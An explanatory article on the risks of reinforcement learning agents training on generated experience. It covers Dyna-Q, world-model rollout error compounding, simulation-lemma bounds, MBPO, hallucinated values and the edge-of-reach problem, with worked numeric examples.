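# Risks of agents training on their own generated experience

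## How an agent comes to train on generated experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment and uses the results to adjust its behaviour so that it collects more reward. The environment may be a video game, a room with a robot arm in it, or a website that a language model operates through a browser. Practising in the environment is slow and expensive, and with a robot or a live website it can cause damage. Since about 1990, researchers have therefore built agents that train partly on generated experience. A learned model predicts how the environment would respond to the agent's actions, and the agent learns from these predictions as though they had actually happened.

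Training on generated experience often works, but it turns the errors of one learned model into training data for another, and in some systems for the same model in the next round. Whether those errors grow or stay within bounds depends on how the parts of the system use one another's outputs.

### States, actions and values

At each moment the agent is in a *state*, for example one square of a maze. It takes an *action*, and the environment returns a number, the *reward*, along with the next state. State, action, reward and next state make up one *transition*. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a *rollout* is the sequence of transitions produced when the agent follows a policy for a while.

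The agent tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The sum is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and γ is 0.95. A goal ten steps away is worth 0.95⁹, or about 0.63.

Most agents keep a *critic*, a learned function that estimates the future reward of an action in a state. The usual symbol for this estimate is Q(s, a). In Q-learning, which Chris Watkins proposed in 1989, the critic also supplies the policy, because the agent simply takes the action with the highest Q, apart from an occasional random one to explore. After each transition from s to s′ the agent makes one correction:

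Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Each update moves the estimate a small fraction α, the step size, towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent observed r and s′, but the value of s′ is the critic's own current estimate. Using an estimate in the target like this is called bootstrapping. It spreads the effect of a reward backwards through the states that lead to it, one step per update, and it spreads errors in the estimates in the same way.

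Many newer systems train the policy as a separate network, which learns to favour the actions that the critic rates highly.

### Collected experience and generated experience

An agent that discards each transition after one update wastes most of what it has learned from the environment. Long-Ji Lin's experience replay instead stores transitions in a *replay buffer*, and the agent repeatedly draws training batches from it. DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning that reached human level on many Atari games in 2015, learns entirely from such a buffer. It still needs about 200 million samples to learn to play.

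A reinforcement learner typically trains on experience that its own policy produced. In the offline variant, it trains instead on a fixed set of transitions that one or more other policies collected. Either way the data has gaps, because the collecting policy determines which states appear in it. If the policy never opens a door, for example, the data contains nothing about the room behind it. But each recorded outcome did occur, so as long as the environment has not changed since, each transition is accurate even if the data as a whole is unrepresentative. This is no longer guaranteed when the outcomes come from a *generator*, meaning any learned model whose outputs serve as training experience, because a generator can produce false outcomes. A transition is *synthetic* if its outcome came from a generator and *real* if its outcome came from the environment.

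If a model perfectly reproduces every transition in the replay buffer, and the agent queries it only about states and actions in the buffer, the resulting updates are indistinguishable from replay. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) makes this point and concludes that an imperfect model should not be expected to beat replay if it only generates outcomes from states the agent has observed. In a like-for-like comparison on Atari, a replay-based agent outscored a well-known model-based agent while using less experience and less computation.

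The same predictions make generated experience both useful and risky. A generator adds something new to the buffer only when it predicts outcomes that the buffer lacks, and no observation has yet checked those predictions.

How the agent uses a prediction also matters. Some agents use a learned model only to look ahead before choosing the next move. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes this from learning in imagination, where prediction errors enter the policy and the critic through their updates. For example, if an agent that only looks ahead predicts a shortcut that does not exist, it will try the shortcut, fail, and collect a real transition that corrects the model. Training on the same prediction would change the agent's critic before it took a step.

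### Dyna-Q, line by line

The simplest complete example is more than thirty years old. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), presented Dyna, a class of agents that run one learning process "alternately on the world and on a learned forward model of the world". Dyna-Q is the member of the class that uses Q-learning. Its generator is a *world model*, which predicts the next state and the reward from a state and an action. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, set out the original algorithm as pseudocode, and one pass through it goes like this:

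1. The agent observes its state s and picks an action a with its policy.
2. The environment returns a reward r and a next state s′.
3. The agent applies the Q-learning update to this real transition.
4. The agent updates the world model with the same transition.
5. The agent picks at random a state it has visited before, and an action it has taken there before.
6. The world model predicts a reward and a next state for that pair.
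7. The agent applies the Q-learning update to this synthetic transition, then repeats steps 5 to 7 until it has made N such updates.

Steps 1 to 3 are ordinary Q-learning. Step 4 fits the generator, which in the simplest version is a table with one row for each pair of state and action, recording what happened the last time the agent tried that pair. Step 5 is a safety measure because the agent only queries the table about pairs it has tried. If the maze is also fixed and deterministic, every synthetic transition is an exact copy of a real one, and Dyna-Q amounts to experience replay. Step 7 uses the same rule as step 3. Afterwards the critic holds one number per pair, with no record of how much of it came from the environment.

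Sutton measured the benefit in a maze of 6 by 9 squares, using a related algorithm, Dyna-AHC, that stores its policy separately from its values. The agents made 0, 10 or 100 synthetic updates for each real step, and Sutton averaged the results over 100 runs of each. With 100 synthetic updates per step, the agent was generally following the shortest path by its fourth trip from start to goal. Values spread back from the goal one step at a time, so without synthetic updates each trip extends the useful part of the policy by only one square. With them, the policy reached almost all the way back to the start by the end of the second trip.

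All this relied on a small maze and a world model stored as a table. If a neural network replaces the table, the world model can generalise to state-action pairs the agent has never tried. This makes it useful in a large environment, but some of its generalisations are wrong. Sutton's follow-up paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991), already allowed for "ofttimes incorrect world models". *Dyna-style learning* is now the general name for updating a critic or policy on a world model's transitions as well as real ones.

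### Four kinds of generator

World models remain the most common source of generated experience. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) narrowly defines a world model in reinforcement learning as a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. An agent can produce whole rollouts by feeding the model's predictions back into it. MBPO keeps its rollouts short and starts them from real states, while the Dreamer family trains its critic and policy entirely on imagined rollouts.

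Another kind of generator produces the state, action and outcome of a transition together. It needs no starting state and builds no rollout. *Synthetic Experience Replay* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2023) does this with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators.

Generative memories come from continual learning, the study of networks that must learn one task after another. Such networks tend to lose earlier skills when they train on something new. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained a generator to imitate the data from earlier tasks, so that the learner could rehearse those tasks without keeping the original data.

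Finally, a language model can act as the environment. When an agent is learning to call software tools or use websites, a second model writes the response the tool or page would have returned, which avoids the cost, instability and privacy problems of live services. The simulator in *ParaAgent* (2026) was trained on 241,949 real request-response pairs. The simulator in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reasons in writing before it predicts the next state and reward. In *EnvACE* (2026), the policy simulates the environment itself. It issues a tool call, writes the response it expects, and conditions its next action on that text.

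### Three questions to ask of any such system

A generator is most reliable near its training data, so it matters whether the agent stays near that data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video world models, contrasts a "data engine", which produces training examples for a learner, with a world model that sits inside the training loop. In the loop, the generated data depends on the current policy. As the policy improves, it takes the rollouts into states that the original training data may hardly cover. The training data can therefore cover the agent's states well in the first round of training and poorly by the tenth.

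In some systems, a person has written a formula or test that computes the reward. In others, the generator also predicts the reward, so one network determines both what happened and whether it was good. Wu and colleagues warn that a simulator that turns failed actions into plausible successes misleads both training and evaluation. Generative memories use labels instead of rewards, and these can also come from a model. In the scheme of Shin and colleagues, an older copy of the learner labels the rehearsed samples.

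The share of real data in training depends on the agent's design. Dyna-Q makes N synthetic updates for every real one, so when N is 10, about nine in ten updates are synthetic. In other systems, the designer fixes a ratio of real to synthetic data or leaves real outcomes out of the policy's training altogether.

Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that plays Minecraft, is a good example. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its world model and a reward predictor on a fixed set of recorded play. They then improved the policy on imagined rollouts alone. Each rollout starts from a real moment in the recordings, but every later outcome and every reward is synthetic. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of an earlier policy trained to imitate the recorded players.

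Although these answers look worrying, Dreamer 4 became the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. So the absence of real outcomes in the policy's batches does not by itself ruin an agent. A good generator, real starting points and a restraint on the policy can evidently compensate for much of that absence.

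### One wrong transition, followed through the loop

An invented case in the maze shows where an error can grow. It uses γ = 0.95, a step size α of 0.1, and a neural network as the world model. The agent is in square x, beside a wall. The real route around the wall to the goal takes ten steps, so the best action in x is worth 0.63. Stepping right only bumps the wall and leaves the agent in x, so that action is worth 0.95 times as much, about 0.60. Square y, on the other side of the wall, is one step from the goal. The critic has all these values right, but the network wrongly predicts that a step right from x leads to y.

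The first place the damage can grow is along the rollout. A simulated rollout that steps right from x continues from y, reaches the goal on the next step and collects a reward of 1. That second prediction is accurate for y, but it and everything later in the rollout are useless for predicting what an agent in x can do. In this example, the false step at least lands on a real square. Aminmansour and colleagues warn that when a network keeps receiving its own slightly wrong predictions as input, the later states may resemble no plausible future.

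The critic then trains on the synthetic transition, which gives "right" a target of 0 + 0.95 × 1, or 0.95. A single update raises the value of "right" in x from 0.599 to 0.634, above the 0.630 of the action that is actually best there, so one false transition is enough to change the agent's preferred move. Bootstrapping then spreads the error to earlier squares. A neighbouring square whose route to the goal runs through x was worth 0.60, and its value rises towards 0.90 as the false value in x rises.

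Real transitions correct the error only slowly. Once "right" is the top-rated action in x, bumping the wall yields a target of 0.95 times the inflated value, so each real update lowers the estimate by only half a per cent. If half of all updates to this pair are real and half repeat the false prediction, the estimate settles at about 0.90, far above the truth. With the other values held fixed, the agent would stop preferring the wall only if false transitions fell below roughly 9 per cent of the updates. The share of real data in a batch therefore matters a great deal, and even a half-and-half mixture does not guarantee that the agent will unlearn the error.

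The choice of policy adds a selection effect. A world model with errors in many squares will overrate some actions and underrate others. These errors do not cancel, because the agent picks the action it rates highest and so tends to choose overrated actions and pass over underrated ones.

What happens next depends on whether the agent goes back to the environment. Two of Sutton's experiments show this for opposite errors in the world model. In the first, Sutton let the agents learn a short path for 1,000 steps, then blocked it and opened a longer one. The model still predicted a passage where there was now a barrier. The Dyna-Q agents kept running into the barrier, collected the transitions that corrected the model, and found the new route after about 800 steps. In the second, Sutton opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps. The model still predicted no way through, so the agents had no reason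 to look, and only the version with an exploration bonus found the shortcut. The bonus is an extra reward for taking an action, and it grows with the square root of the time since the agent last tried that action.

Overestimates tend to lead the agent to places where real experience will correct them. This is harmless when a maze agent bumps into a wall, but it can be harmful in other settings. Underestimates can last indefinitely. An agent such as Dreamer 4, which collects no new data while it trains, has neither kind of error corrected this way.

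The last place is the retraining of the generator. If the designer refits the world model on real transitions only, the agent's collisions with the wall enter the training set and the false passage should fade. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) builds on this idea for robots. It reports that a fixed simulator can stop matching a policy that keeps changing, so it fine-tunes the video world model on rollouts from each improved policy. After two rounds, real-world success rose by 36.7% on one task and 26.6% on another.

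If synthetic transitions also enter the training set, a false one, such as a passage through a wall, becomes apparent evidence that the passage exists. *ParaAgent* has a mild form of this problem without any retraining. Its simulator adds its own outputs to a cache of real responses, so an agent that repeats a request can get the same invented answer again. Generative replay reuses generated data by design. Each new generator trains on real data from the current task mixed with samples from the previous generator, and those samples are its only data for older tasks.

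## Prediction errors that grow along a simulated rollout

The false step through the maze wall was a single wrong prediction. Over a longer rollout, even a model that is nearly right at every step can drift into states the environment would never produce, because each prediction is the input for the next.

### From one wrong pixel to a useless rollout

*Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (Talvitie, 2014) uses a toy game called Mini-Golf to show how prediction errors grow along a simulated rollout. The screen is 20 by 3 black-and-white pixels, with a ball, a wall, and a pit whose cover slides back and forth. The agent only decides when to hit the ball. The ball then rolls right, knocks the wall down, bounces back to the left edge and rolls right again. If the cover is in the right place when the ball reaches the pit, the ball crosses and the agent collects a reward of 1.

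The world model predicts each pixel from a small patch around it in the two previous frames. A patch 9 pixels wide is enough for perfect predictions, but Talvitie limited the model to 7. For a pixel right beside the ball, the narrower patch does not show whether there is a wall nearby, so the model cannot reliably predict whether the ball will bounce. Eventually in a rollout it makes a wrong prediction and produces a stray black pixel of a kind that never appeared in a real frame. The predictions for the neighbouring pixels then depend on a pattern absent from the training data, so they go wrong too, and within a few frames the ball has disappeared into noise. An agent that used these rollouts to choose its moves did no better than one acting at random.

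Errors grow along a rollout for two reasons. First, each prediction starts from the previous one, so mistakes carry forward, as in the maze, where everything after the false step described the wrong future. Second, the wrong state may be unlike anything in the training data, and then the model also makes larger errors at each step.

Training on real histories does not solve the second problem. Every input in the training set really happened, so the training never penalises a bad response to a flawed input. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch in a modern video model for robots. The model receives six recent frames and the robot's planned movements, and generates the next five frames from three cameras. The six frames are real in training, but in a rollout they soon consist entirely of the model's own output, and within seconds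 a bowl on the table turns into a blob. Bardhan and colleagues argue that collecting more recordings would not help, because recordings contain no imperfect histories.

### The simulation lemma

How much these errors distort an agent's value estimates is an old question in reinforcement learning theory. The standard answer is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. In words: if a world model's rewards and next-state probabilities are close to the real ones in every state, then the value of any policy in the model is close to its value in the environment. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it like this, for rewards between 0 and 1:

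|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V is the policy's real value from some state and V̂ is its value in the model. ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward. ε_T is the largest gap between the real and predicted next-state probabilities, and half of it is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent, which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Reward errors are multiplied by this horizon once, but transition errors are multiplied by it twice because they can occur at any step and can affect all the rewards after it.

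The lemma quickly becomes uninformative. With γ = 0.99, perfect reward predictions, and a model that misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step, it bounds the value error at 99, when no value can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr found that the bound is loose because the usual proof double counts errors. It adds another 1 per cent at every step, even for rollouts that have already gone wrong, so the total probability counted as misplaced eventually exceeds 100 per cent. They instead tracked the overlap between the real and simulated distributions over states, which shrinks by at most 1 per cent per step, so at least 0.99ᵗ of it remains after t steps. This lowers the bound from 99 to about 50.

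A simple example proves that no tighter bound is possible from these two error measures alone. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and its policy has a value of 100. In the model, the agent has a 1 per cent chance at each step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward. The same policy then has a value of about 50, so a steady error of 1 per cent can roughly halve a value estimate. Lobel and Parr show that if the agent adopts the policy that is best in the model, its loss compared with the truly best policy is at most twice the bound.

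### Separating reward error from dynamics error

Probabilities are a harsh measure for a robot. If the model places the arm a millimetre from where it really ends up, every bit of the probability is in the wrong place, though the prediction may be perfectly usable. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, measure the error as a distance instead, building on earlier work by Kavosh Asadi and colleagues, and they give the learned reward its own term. Their bound on the gap between a policy's real and simulated return is

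gap ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + γ L_r (1 + L_π) ε_dyn / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π)) ]

Here ε_rew is the largest error in any predicted reward, and ε_dyn is the largest distance between a predicted next state and the real one. The Lipschitz constants L_f, L_π and L_r limit how much the outputs of the dynamics, policy and reward functions can change per unit of change in their inputs. If L_f is 0.5, for instance, two states 1 unit apart will be at most 0.5 apart after the same action.

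The proof compares the real and simulated rollouts step by step. When their states differ, the policy may also choose different actions, and the next step multiplies the distance between the states by at most L = L_f(1 + L_π). Each step also adds a new error of up to ε_dyn, so after t steps the distance is at most ε_dyn(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹). This bound levels off if L is below 1, grows linearly if L equals 1, and grows exponentially if L is above 1. The proof then converts distance into reward error and sums the discounted errors over the steps.

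With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5, L_π = 1 and L_r = 1, the coefficient on reward error is 1/0.1, or 10. The coefficient on dynamics error is (0.9 × 1 × 2) / (0.1 × 0.1), or 180. An error of 0.01 in every predicted reward can shift the return by up to 0.1, while the same error in every predicted state can shift it by up to 1.8.

The bound holds only for deterministic dynamics and only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is less than 1, which means that the discount shrinks later rewards faster than the rollouts drift apart. In the example this product is 0.9. Raising L_f slightly, to 0.55, brings the product to 0.99 and the coefficient on dynamics error to 1,800. At 0.56 the bound no longer holds. The condition is demanding because an environment in which objects stay where they are has an L_f of at least 1, since two states that differ now will differ just as much a moment later. With γ at 0.9, L_π would then have to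 be below about 0.11, so the policy could hardly react to what it sees. Timor and colleagues leave open what happens when the condition fails.

Dynamics error also seems harder to reduce than reward error. In a synthetic control task, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as much training data cut the reward error about ninefold but the dynamics error by little more than a fifth. They note that the reward is a single number while the next state has many dimensions, so the exact ratio will vary between tasks.

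Learned rewards can still be unsafe despite their small coefficient. Both ε's are maxima over all states, including the garbled ones that only a rollout reaches, so a test on real data does not measure them. In one version of Talvitie's Mini-Golf, the screen displays the final score, and a reward predictor trained on real frames correctly learned to rely on the digit. In rollouts the digit came out garbled, the reward predictions became erratic, and planning failed. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) therefore trains the reward predictor on simulated states as well as real ones.

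Timor and colleagues tested their inequality on 525 configurations, each with an environment, a policy and a deliberately perturbed model. It held in all of them, as it should, but the bound was usually very loose. The median ratio of the bound to the actual gap was about 29 on a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, and about 286 on a synthetic benchmark. In the worst configuration on each benchmark, however, the gap came within about 0.1 per cent of the bound.

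Because the guarantee is so loose, a large bound is not evidence that training will fail, and comparing two systems' bounds is not a reliable way to pick the better one. A small bound does rule out a large gap. The nearly tight cases show that nobody can prove a much smaller bound from the same constants and errors, so any better guarantee has to use more information about the environment. The medians may make trained agents look better than they are, because their tendency to pick overrated actions could put them closer to the worst case than a policy chosen without regard to the model.

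### Short rollouts from real states

If errors grow with the length of a rollout, the obvious remedy is to stop early. But a rollout that begins at the start of a task and stops after ten steps never reaches the rest of the task. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, got around this by starting their rollouts in the middle. Their algorithm, Model-Based Policy Optimization or MBPO, works as follows:

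1. Fit seven neural networks to all the real transitions collected so far. Each network predicts a probability distribution over the reward and next state.
2. Let the agent take one step in the environment, and add the real transition to the replay buffer.
3. Draw 400 states at random from the buffer. From each, run the current policy for k steps in the world model, using one of the seven networks at random for each prediction.
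4. Store these synthetic transitions in a second buffer, and make 20 to 40 updates of the policy and critic on batches from it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times, then return to step 1.

When each simulated rollout is limited to k steps, errors can grow for at most k steps, but the rollouts still start from every part of the task that the agent has visited. With k = 1, the scheme is close to Dyna-Q. The critic still has to estimate everything that happens after the k steps, so short rollouts rely less on the world model and more on the critic.

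Janner and colleagues also derived a bound for this scheme. The policy's real return is at least its return under the branched rollouts minus a penalty of

2 r_max [ γᵏ⁺¹ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m / (1 − γ) ]

where r_max is the largest possible reward. ε_π measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error on the states the current policy visits. The first two terms are the price of starting from states that an older policy chose, and they shrink as k grows. The last term is the price of using the model, and it rises with k.

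It follows that lengthening the rollout from k steps to k + 1 lowers the penalty only if ε_m is smaller than γᵏε_π. With γ = 0.9, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.05, the best length is 7 steps. If ε_m is 0.1 or more, the best length is zero and the agent should not use the model.

However, the designer does not know ε_m, because the model's validation error comes from data that the older policy collected, and the current policy may visit states where the model is worse. Janner and colleagues first assumed the worst and added 2ε_π to the measured error. Each extra step then adds at least 2ε_π of error and removes at most ε_π, so the best rollout length is always zero, which, taken literally, means not using their algorithm.

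They addressed this by training a model on one policy's data, improving the policy further, and measuring the model's error on each new version without retraining it. The error rose as the policy moved away from the original, but it rose more slowly when the model had seen more data. With a realistic rate in place of the worst case, the best rollout length can be above zero. The argument for short rollouts therefore depends on how well a particular model generalises, not only on the theorem.

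MBPO did well on the simulated robots that Janner and colleagues used, but much less well in later tests on other benchmarks. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it performed as well after 300,000 real steps as the same learning algorithm without a model did after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule raised the rollout length k gradually from 1 to 15 as the model improved. Keeping k at 1 throughout preserved much of the benefit, and Janner and colleagues call this baseline "surprisingly difficult to beat". The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but training on them worked less well than training on shorter ones. At 500 steps, the predictions were too poor for effective learning.

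Later work has moved away from using one short rollout length for every state. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) ends each rollout based on the model's uncertainty, so rollouts run longer where uncertainty is low. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that longer rollouts produced better robot policies over the whole range it tested. This may be because its reward is a single success signal, so a rollout that stops before the robot succeeds contains nothing to learn from. The result also depended on an unusually stable world model. On the same long tasks, a comparison model's predictions had begun to deviate badly by step 50 in several rollouts and were severely corrupted by step 100.

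### Training a model on its own predictions

Talvitie addressed the Mini-Golf failure by changing what the model trains on. The method, Hallucinated Replay, takes a real sequence of frames and replaces one or more of the input frames with the model's own samples, but keeps the real next frame as the target. The model thus trains to predict the correct frame from the kind of flawed inputs it will receive in a rollout.

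In Mini-Golf, the retrained model still drew the stray black pixel because its patches were still too narrow. But it had learned that a lone black pixel turns white in the next frame, so the error no longer spread, and planning became nearly perfect. The model's one-step accuracy on real data was no better than before, and was much worse for one variant of the method. One-step accuracy, the usual measure of a world model, can therefore be a bad guide to whether its rollouts are useful.

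When Talvitie widened the patches so that a perfect model was possible, ordinary training did slightly better than Hallucinated Replay. The method also assumes a deterministic environment. Suppose a coin lands heads in the recording and the model samples tails. A perfect model would then predict that the coin will keep showing tails, but training would count this as an error because the recording shows heads.

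Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that error on the model's own samples gives a tighter bound on the value error than ordinary one-step error does, provided the environment is deterministic and the rollout's actions do not depend on the state. The paper also found that training on these samples can backfire. In a shooting game for which a perfect model was available, performance got worse as the training rollouts grew longer. In a long rollout, a target might vanish from the simulated screen but remain on the real one. Training on that pair of screens trained the model to predict that targets can appear out of nowhere, which made its next rollouts, and so its next training inputs, worse. Generators trained on generated data can pass errors to their successors in a similar way, although here every training target came from the real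 environment. Talvitie could stop the loop by training a separate model for each step of the rollout. Keeping the training rollouts short also helped, but without any guarantee.

*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes a method that avoids the feedback by predicting the distant end state directly, without generating the steps in between. This removes one source of compounding error. But a Dyna-style agent trains on the intermediate transitions, so it still needs step-by-step rollouts.

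Bardhan and colleagues applied training on a model's own rollouts to robot video. They had an existing world model, Ctrl-World, generate between zero and nine clips in a row from a real starting frame, each conditioned on the previous one. The model then generated 16 alternative continuations of this history, which included any errors accumulated so far. They scored each continuation by its visual similarity to the real recording, then adjusted the model towards the best ones and away from the worst.

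On rollouts of about 11 seconds, a standard measure of perceptual error fell by 14 per cent on the external cameras. The new model beat the original on about 98 per cent of the validation recordings, and human raters preferred its videos 174 times to 43. Bardhan and colleagues also tried plain regression, training the model on its own flawed histories with the real frames as targets, which is essentially Hallucinated Replay. On a slightly shorter test, this scored 0.868 for structural similarity on the external cameras, against 0.872 for the full method with reinforcement learning, so the model's exposure to its own mistakes may well account for most of the improvement.

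Better video also seems to make better training data. Bardhan and colleagues fine-tuned a robot policy on 50 rollouts from each world model and tested it on a real robot that had to pick up one of four blocks. Average task progress was 0.35 before fine-tuning, 0.56 with rollouts from the original model and 0.67 with rollouts from the improved one. With only five trials per block, the difference between 0.56 and 0.67 is suggestive at best.

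Errors still accumulated in the improved model, only more slowly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) likewise finds that several remedies for compounding error are useful but none eliminates it. The robot method's scores measure visual likeness, so they do not directly penalise a rollout that looks right but breaks the laws of physics. The method also can only score a rollout if a real recording of the same actions exists, so when a policy under training tries actions that nobody recorded, there are no real frames to correct the model's predictions.

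## False values learned from simulated transitions

Short rollouts limit how far prediction errors can compound, but even one simulated step can give the critic a false value. Real experience may then correct that value slowly or not at all.

### A value for a place that does not exist

An agent is in square p of a room, against the left wall. As in the earlier maze, γ is 0.95 and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so no action can be worth more than 1. The best action in p is worth 0.63. Stepping left only bumps the agent into the wall and is worth 0.60.

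Everywhere else in the room, a step left moves the agent one square to the left. A neural-network world model that has learned this pattern may apply it at the wall too, and predict that a step left from p ends at w, a point inside the wall. The critic is also a neural network, so it returns a number for w even though the agent can never be there. That number, say 3, depends only on the critic's initial weights and on how it generalises from nearby squares.

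The synthetic update moves the value of "left" in p towards 0 + 0.95 × 3, or 2.85. With a step size of 0.1, one update raises it from 0.60 to about 0.82, above the value of the best action. If half of the updates to this action are real and half repeat the false prediction, the estimate settles at about 2.7.

In the earlier example, the false step landed on a real square whose value was correct. Here, the value of w is not based on any reward. Bumping into the wall can still correct the estimate for "left" and the model's prediction. But the agent can never visit w, so no real transition starts there and its value stays near 3. Any other false prediction that ends at w will use that value.

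Aminmansour and colleagues call such values hallucinated. Their Hallucinated Value Hypothesis is that an agent learns a worse policy when it updates the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones. They also apply the term to the values of real states that the agent rarely visits, since the critic has had little chance to learn those values. Hallucinated values can also be too low, and like other underestimates, these can last indefinitely.

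### Forward and backward models

If the hypothesis is right, an algorithm may avoid the problem by never using the values of simulated states as targets for updating the values of real states. Two design choices determine whether an algorithm meets this condition.

One is the direction of the model. The world models so far have all been forward models, which predict where an action leads. A backward or *predecessor model* takes a state and an action and predicts where the agent was before it took that action. The other choice is the length of the update. A one-step update moves each state towards the value of the state right after it. A multi-step update adds up the rewards along several steps and uses only the value of the state at the end. Combining the two choices gives four variants of Dyna:

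| Variant | Values that change | Where the target value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, one-step | The real starting state, then each simulated state | The next simulated state |
| Forward, multi-step | Only the real starting state | The latest simulated state |
| Backward, one-step | Each predicted predecessor | The state after it, which is the real starting state only on the first step |
| Backward, multi-step | Each predicted predecessor | The real state where the rollout started |

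Both forward variants update p's value towards w's as soon as the model predicts the false step. The one-step variant may correct some of the error later. If its rollout continues from w and the model predicts a way back into the room, the critic updates w's value towards that of a real square, and w's value starts to fall from 3. The multi-step variant never updates w.

The first step of the backward one-step variant does little harm. If the model wrongly predicts that the agent reached p from w, the critic updates w towards p. But if the rollout goes back another step and the model predicts that the agent reached w from p, the critic updates p towards w. Aminmansour and colleagues introduced the backward multi-step variant, which avoids this by always taking the target value from the real state where the rollout started. It is the only one of the four variants that never updates a real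 state towards a simulated one, however far back the rollout goes. The backward one-step variant also avoids such updates if it stops after a single step, which makes it a useful control in experiments.

Updating w can still affect real squares, because changing a neural network's output for one input also changes its output for similar inputs. Aminmansour and colleagues argue that this matters less with a large enough network, which can fit the odd value without changing its other outputs much.

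But backward models do not protect against every false transition. In the earlier maze example, both squares were real. A backward model that wrongly predicted x as a predecessor of y would inflate the value of x just as much.

Predecessor models are also harder to learn than forward models. Several states can lead to the same next state, and which of them most likely came before it depends on the policy, which changes during training. Aminmansour and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by collecting the model's initial training data with a fixed policy.

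### BorderWorld and three standard tasks

The first test of the four variants used BorderWorld, a grid of 42 by 42 squares with a goal in the centre and a border that the agent cannot enter. The world model was perfect except that it wrongly predicted that the agent could step into the border and between border squares. Every value started at 1, so the border looked as good as the goal.

Each agent took 250,000 steps, and the results are averages over 30 runs. The three variants that update real states towards simulated ones improved slightly, then stopped improving. After 100,000 steps, their critics still gave high values to the squares along the border, and the agents headed there instead of to the goal. The multi-step and one-step backward agents both collected far more reward. In the two failing one-step variants, the values of the border squares had begun to fall, so these agents might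 have recovered eventually.

BorderWorld shows that hallucinated values can ruin an agent, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because the experimenters introduced both the flawed predictions and the misleading initial values. They therefore ran the same algorithms on three standard tasks: Catcher, in which a paddle catches falling objects; PuddleWorld, in which the agent crosses a plane while avoiding puddles; and CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. The world models were neural networks trained on 100,000 real transitions, with no added errors, and the critics started from random weights.

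On Catcher and PuddleWorld, the three suspect variants did worse than Q-learning without a model. They made the same real updates as Q-learning, so the synthetic updates must have caused the worse performance. The backward multi-step variant did best on all three tasks. On CartPole, though, two of the suspect variants also beat Q-learning, which the hypothesis does not predict.

Retraining the world model every 32 steps did not remove the problem. It generally helped the forward variants more than the backward ones, and made some backward ones much worse. The backward multi-step variant still performed best on Catcher and PuddleWorld, while the differences between variants on CartPole shrank.

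These results fit the hypothesis but do not isolate it, because multi-step updates also spread rewards faster. The faster spread seems to matter, since the backward agent that stopped after one step did worse than Q-learning on PuddleWorld even though it never updated real states towards simulated ones.

### Real states with untrained values

Even a real state can have a misleading value. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu et al., 2024) describes states that exist and that the world model predicts correctly, but whose values the critic never learns.

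In the systems Sims and colleagues studied, the agent has a fixed set of recorded transitions and trains on k-step rollouts that start from recorded states. If k is 10, a state at least ten steps away from every recorded state can only occur at the end of a rollout. They call this an edge-of-reach state. The critic uses the state's value as a target for the state before it, but never updates that value, because no simulated transition starts there. If the untrained value happens to be high, bootstrapping spreads it to earlier states and the policy starts to head for the edge-of-reach state.

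Researchers tested whether prediction errors were the main problem by replacing the learned model in a leading algorithm with the true simulator, leaving everything else the same. If they were, scores should have risen. Instead, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, the score fell from 88 to 7 on one two-legged walking dataset and from 113 to 6 on one hopping dataset. Scores fell by more than 80 per cent on five of the six hopping and walking datasets, though a third simulated robot, HalfCheetah, was much less affected. The original algorithm penalises transitions about which its model is uncertain. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty disappeared, and it had happened to keep the policy away from states at the edge of what the simulated rollouts could reach.

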